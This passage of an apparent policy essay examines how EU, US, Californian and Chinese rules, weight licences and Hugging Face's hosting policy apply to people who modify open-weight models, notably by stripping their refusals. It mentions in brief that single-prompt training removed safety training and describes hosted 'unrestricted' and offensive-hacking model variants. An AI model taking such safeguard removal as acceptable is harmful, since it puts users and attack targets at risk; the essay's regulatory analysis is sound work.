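The words "significant change" can therefore cover a modification that takes little compute, but a modifier who reads the Commission's answers would reasonably conclude that they don't. The Commission could change this interpretation without new legislation. It says in the guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, and that its approach may change as technology and the market change.

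It does not appear to have done so yet. The Digital Omnibus, adopted in 2026, was the first major revision to how the Act takes effect. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes delays to some requirements, simpler duties for smaller organisations and wider bans on sexual deepfakes, but no change to the rule on modifiers. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

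### What the duties amount to

A modifier who becomes a provider must document the model for regulators and companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties cover only the modification. Someone who edited the weights without using any data would have to describe the edit but would have no new training content to summarise.

If the original model has systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified one does too. The new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission can demand information, order a model's recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

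Providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk have much lighter duties. They don't have to supply the technical documentation or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of training content. These remaining duties require almost nothing of someone who edits a model without data, even if the Commission treats the edit as significant.

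The Act also defines placing a model on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the supplier charges for it. A person who modifies a model and runs it at home has not supplied it to anyone. A hobbyist who uploads a modified model can fairly argue that the activity isn't commercial, but a start-up that sells access to one can't.

| Party | Main duties under the AI Act |
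|---|---|
| Developer | documentation, copyright policy, training summary; with systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| Modifier, significant change | the same kinds of duty, with documentation limited to the modification |
| Modifier, smaller change | none as provider of the model |
| Host | none as provider, if somebody else developed and uploaded the model |
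| Company that builds the model into a product | rules for AI systems, which depend on the product's purpose |
| Deployer | for high-risk uses, human oversight and monitoring, among others |

If a foreign developer has clearly excluded the EU from a model's distribution, a company that puts the model into a product there anyway becomes the provider of the whole model. It then takes on a provider's duties, whether or not it changed any weights.

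The guidelines don't say who is responsible for a change that falls below the threshold. Orrick infers that responsibility stays with the original provider, with a likely exception if the modifier releases the model under its own name. The Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the developer what they did, so Orrick advises developers to write reporting duties, audit rights, limits on fine-tuning and compensation for fines into their contracts. This can work between two companies that know each other, but a developer that lets anyone download its weights doesn't know who its modifiers are.

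It is also unclear whether repeated modifications count together toward the one-third threshold. Orrick advises a company that modifies the same model several times to keep a running total. When strangers each fine-tune the previous person's upload, they may never keep such a total, and each may stay far below the threshold.

### Measuring effort or measuring risk

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that people can apply it before they start training. A modifier knows roughly how many tokens it will train on, so it can estimate the total compute without laboratory tests. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson who made a similar case for the 10²³ criterion, saying companies could apply it fairly easily.

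Nearly everyone who adapts a model for ordinary business will also stay below the threshold. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own forms, for example, will use far less compute. If GPUs run at 40% of the speed assumed for GLM-5.3 and cost $2 an hour, using 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations would take about 2.3 million GPU-hours and cost $4.6 million. A company that can afford that can usually afford the documentation too.

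The objection to the one-third threshold is that the amount of compute used to modify a model has become a poor guide to the effect. Microsoft's single-prompt training undid the safety training of every model in its test, while a company could spend millions on improving a model's Finnish without making it more dangerous. The Commission's reasons for the threshold fit the Finnish example better. It expects a modification that large to involve a lot of data, which matters for copyright, and to change the model in ways that regulators and other companies should know about. The threshold is therefore a defensible test of who should publish a training summary, but a much weaker test of who has made a model dangerous.

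A test based on capability or risk would depend on what the model does after the change. Article 25 of the EU AI Act already applies something close to this to complete AI systems. Someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider, regardless of how much computing they used. A capability or risk test for models would cover changes that remove refusals or teach dangerous skills, and it wouldn't become outdated each time someone finds a method that needs less computing.

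But a small business may lack the money or skill to run the tests, and two competent testers can get different results from the same weights. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also remove refusals by accident, so a software company that trains a model on its own code could become responsible for systemic risk without suspecting that anything had changed. Requiring every modifier to rule this out first would remove most of the certainty that the Commission wanted.

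Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by keeping the compute threshold for documentation and adding a separate duty for anyone who knowingly removes safeguards from a systemic-risk model and distributes the result. This duty would not apply to the software company and would not require measuring compute. It would be easy to apply to uploaders who advertise what they did, though many would presumably stop advertising. It would also need an exception for security testing and research, and people would argue about the limits of that exception.

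### US federal policy

No federal policy requires AI developers to build particular safeguards into their models, as SUN MEDIA noted in September 2026, so someone who removes safeguards from a model doesn't violate such a policy. The main federal document is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June and the Federal Register published. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

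The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, based on a classified assessment of their hacking ability. The order doesn't mention open-weight or modified models, and it rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence for publishing or distributing new models. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That puts criminal responsibility on the attacker, and the order adds no duty for whoever prepared the model.

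The framework that followed in August exempts open models, according to three people familiar with it cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. The White House still hadn't published the text by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so these accounts rest on unnamed sources.

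On this description, the framework probably doesn't cover the American start-up that sells GLM-5.3 without refusals. The start-up might count as the maker of a closed American model if it doesn't release its altered weights, but GLM-5.3 is worse at hacking than the best American models. Even if the framework covered the product, taking part would be voluntary.

The largest closed developers have faced government limits on who can use their models, despite the "voluntary" label. In June, the administration had Anthropic block foreign nationals from using two new models, and the company took both offline. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers, according to O'Brien's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, objected that research on one of the Anthropic models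 had shown no risks that weren't also present in publicly available models, including Chinese ones.

The result is hard to justify on security grounds alone, because closed models, which their developers can still monitor and withdraw, have had the closest scrutiny, while downloadable models get none. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy. The US government wants American companies to offer an alternative to cheap Chinese models, and reviewing American open models wouldn't stop anyone from downloading a Chinese one such as GLM-5.3.

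### California and China

States have gone further than the federal government. California and New York have laws on frontier models, and bipartisan draft legislation in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

California's main law of this kind, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer's own later fine-tuning counts towards the total, and the developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version. But the law applies only to people who have used, or intend to use, that much computing themselves, so it doesn't cover someone who spends a few thousand dollars altering another company's model.

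An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required the original developer to take reasonable care over versions that other people derived from its model, until one of them used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Responsibility would then have passed to the modifier. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

California regulates one kind of modification whatever its cost. Its AI Transparency Act requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to mark what their systems produce. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed a system's ability to add the marks, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment also bars sites that offer model weights for download from knowingly offering generators that lack the required marking. Lawmakers can evidently write a duty around a specific safeguard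 and apply it to hosts, though it is far easier to check whether a model marks its output than whether it still refuses harmful requests.

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They make whoever offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China responsible for its content, whether they trained the model, modified it or only licensed it, and regardless of how much compute they used. A company that offered a modified GLM-5.3 to the Chinese public would be responsible for the model's output. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China, so they apply much less to a modifier who works privately or serves only customers abroad.

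### What a licence can forbid

A developer can also try to restrict how people modify a model through the licence on its weights. Many open-weight models use the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, which both allow modification for any purpose, so a person who removes such a model's refusals does not breach its licence.

A developer that adopts a stricter licence can lose the lighter treatment that the EU's AI Act gives free and open-source models. To qualify, the licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A ban on commercial use disqualifies it, as does a clause that requires large users to buy a separate licence. But the Commission allows proportionate safety terms that restrict use in areas that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

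A developer could probably forbid using its model for cyberattacks on this basis. A ban on removing refusals is riskier, because it limits modification itself, and the Commission says anyone must be free to alter the model without restrictions. The most dangerous models, those with systemic risk, don't get the exemption anyway, so their developers lose nothing under this rule by forbidding the removal of safeguards.

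Enforcing the ban would normally fall to the developer, because only the licensor can usually sue for breach, not regulators or victims. Few developers would go to that trouble over a model they gave away. The developer would first have to identify the uploader, and might need a court to make the hosting site disclose what it knows about the account, which could be only a throwaway email address. If the uploader lived in another country, the developer would have to sue there or find a court willing to act from abroad. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training program, rather than a person, sets their values.

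### What hosting platforms remove

A hosting site can act without knowing who the uploader is. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Because the policy depends on a model's purpose, it may not cover a model that lacks refusals but wasn't designed for attacks.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, the site still hosted two other models from the same pseudonymous uploader, an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 and another version of GLM-5.3 that users could download only after accepting conditions. Other uploaders' models openly labelled for offensive use also remained. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

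If the label made the difference, the rule is easy to avoid, because an uploader can rename the same weights. A stricter policy could depend on how the model responds to requests for malicious code, which the site could test. But many of the more than 6,500 models tagged as lacking refusals would presumably fail, including those that security staff use for legitimate work. Hugging Face could instead limit such models to users who have verified their identity, not just clicked to accept conditions. Fine-tuning services can require the same verification from their customers.

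The law puts little pressure on Hugging Face to decide whether to host models without refusals. In the EU, the provider is the person who develops and uploads a model, not the repository. The Digital Services Act, a separate law, can make a host liable if it knows about illegal content and leaves it up, but a model without refusals isn't illegal merely because it will answer a harmful question. For now, whether such a model stays online depends mostly on how Hugging Face interprets its own policy.
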